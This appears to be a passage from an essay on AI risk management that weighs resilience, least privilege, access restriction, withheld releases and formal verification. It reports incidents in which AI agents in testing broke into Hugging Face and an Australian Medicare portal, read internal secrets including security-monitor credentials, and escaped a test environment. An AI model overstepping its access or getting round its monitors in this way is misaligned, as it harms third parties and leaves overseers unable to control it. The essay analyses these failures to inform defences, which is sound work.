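Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Dubach relays in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents' first known action was on 9 July, they entered the company's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Hugging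 Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. By then Hugging Face had cancelled the stolen credentials. This is good evidence for resilience, since the target's defences ended the attack a week before the developer knew its agents were responsible.

The Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence for defence in depth. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A monitor is a less independent safeguard if the agents it watches can read its credentials. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the incident looked only at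 events from 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request. Their review therefore didn't cover the earlier warning signs.

The Medicare case took much longer, and finding the incident accounted for only part of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare 29 days later. The email went to a public inbox, where staff saw it the next afternoon, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard.

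The agency could have investigated a month earlier if OpenAI had told it as soon as it knew. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the company's reporting framework allows more time before publishing cases that involve third parties, for security reasons. The risk of announcing a weakness before its owner has fixed it is a reason to delay telling the public, but not the owner. Better monitoring would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew, but only a stricter duty to notify could have shortened the 29 days it then took to tell the agency.

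Nobody on the Australian side had noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. A target's defences therefore may not catch a breach that the developer misses. The table also excludes incidents that nobody has discovered, so the typical delay is probably longer than these dates suggest.

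The incidents also weaken an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2025. They reasoned that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, and that a system that took instructions too literally would fail early. In 2026, agents still in testing reached real companies and a government website, though nobody had meant to give them that access.

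### Harm that no patch undoes

Suppose a failure does damage $L_0$ immediately and a further $\ell$ each day until someone stops it after $T$ days. The total is

$$L_0 + \ell T.$$

Quick discovery and repair reduce only the second part. They help a lot when a model gives slightly bad advice to many people for weeks. When nearly all the harm happens at once, repair can only protect people who might be harmed later.

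Death is the clearest example of harm that a later fix cannot undo. If a chatbot contributes to a suicide, a patch may prevent others, but even a debugger who removed every fault the first time it caused harm would have found this one only after someone had died.

Hugging Face could make its stolen credentials useless by cancelling them, but a leaked medical history can't be replaced. Cyprus Mail lists a 2022 breach at Medibank, an Australian health insurer, that involved personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. The Medicare portal contained no individual records, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, though the agent did reach aggregate statistics and internal file names. Keeping patient data off a public-facing system provided resilience by limiting the damage after the access controls had failed and while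 nobody was watching.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible too, because the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor still support open models, arguing that these models spread defensive tools, allow more researchers to study safety, and reduce dependence on a few companies. They acknowledge that openness could make a future superintelligent system harder to control. People who consider that a serious possibility have a strong reason to keep the ability to withdraw a model.

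### Narrower use, restricted access and withheld releases

Giving a system fewer ways to do harm is often the cheapest alternative to another patch. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that each program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that books travel needs to search for flights and pay for them, but not to delete files or read its owner's medical records. If 10,000 such agents each make a serious mistake once in 1,000 days and can each spend at most €500 a day, wrong purchases will cost no more than €5,000 a day on average. The limit has to cover total daily spending, since an agent restricted only to €500 per purchase could make the same mistake a hundred times.

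Restricting a system to narrower uses makes it less useful, and people are likely to relax restrictions that keep getting in their way. Restrictions can also fail. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of a test environment they were supposed to stay inside.

A developer can also restrict who uses a feature. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Restricting access greatly reduces the number of people who can search for failures and lets the company watch the remaining users more closely. But attackers may steal an approved user's account, and a hospital security team outside the group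 loses a tool that could have found the hospital's weaknesses before attackers did.

Restrictions also lose their value as other models catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. They think restricting access can help in the short run, but that governments would need ever stricter controls on research and publication to maintain it. They compare this with American attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Even a delay of a few months may be enough for hospitals to fix their most serious weaknesses, if somebody pays for the work.

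Withholding a model altogether protects the public from failures that the developer has found but can't yet fix. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Users lose the model's benefits, and the company loses revenue and may fall behind competitors. The company also loses the chance to discover failures that only public use would have exposed.

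Withholding a release would not have prevented the incidents at Hugging Face or Medicare, because they happened in the developer's own tests. To prevent such incidents, a company has to restrict internal use too, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-horizon model in July.

### Proofs about a model of the world

A more ambitious alternative is to prove that a system is safe before using it, as Dijkstra wanted programmers to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Such a proof would cover ordinary use, rare inputs and inputs found by people deliberately looking for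 failures, without anyone having to test each case.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody can specify the physical world well enough for such proofs to provide strong guarantees about it. A proof that an agent will never cause a chemical plant to release a toxic gas, for instance, would need an accurate description of the plant's pipes and valves, their wear, and what the staff might do. If there is a probability $\epsilon$ that the world model leaves out something that matters, the proof supports only

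$$P(\text{harm}) \leq \epsilon,$$

even if every step of the mathematics is correct. With a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious omission, nobody can use the proof to claim a risk of one in a million. Engineers would have to estimate $\epsilon$ by observing and testing the plant, so they would face much the same limits as before.

Dickson's objection is strongest against broad promises such as "this system will not harm anyone". Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact, allowing for a wide range of possibilities. This would reduce $\epsilon$, but a system that must be safe under every possibility the model allows may be able to do very little.

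It is easier to prove claims about the barriers around an AI system than about the system itself. For example, "The total paid out today never exceeds €500" is a precise statement about a short program, and a programmer may well be able to prove it without knowing how the agent works. The bank's computers still have to run that program correctly. The limit also covers only money, so the agent could stay within it and still send someone a cruel message.
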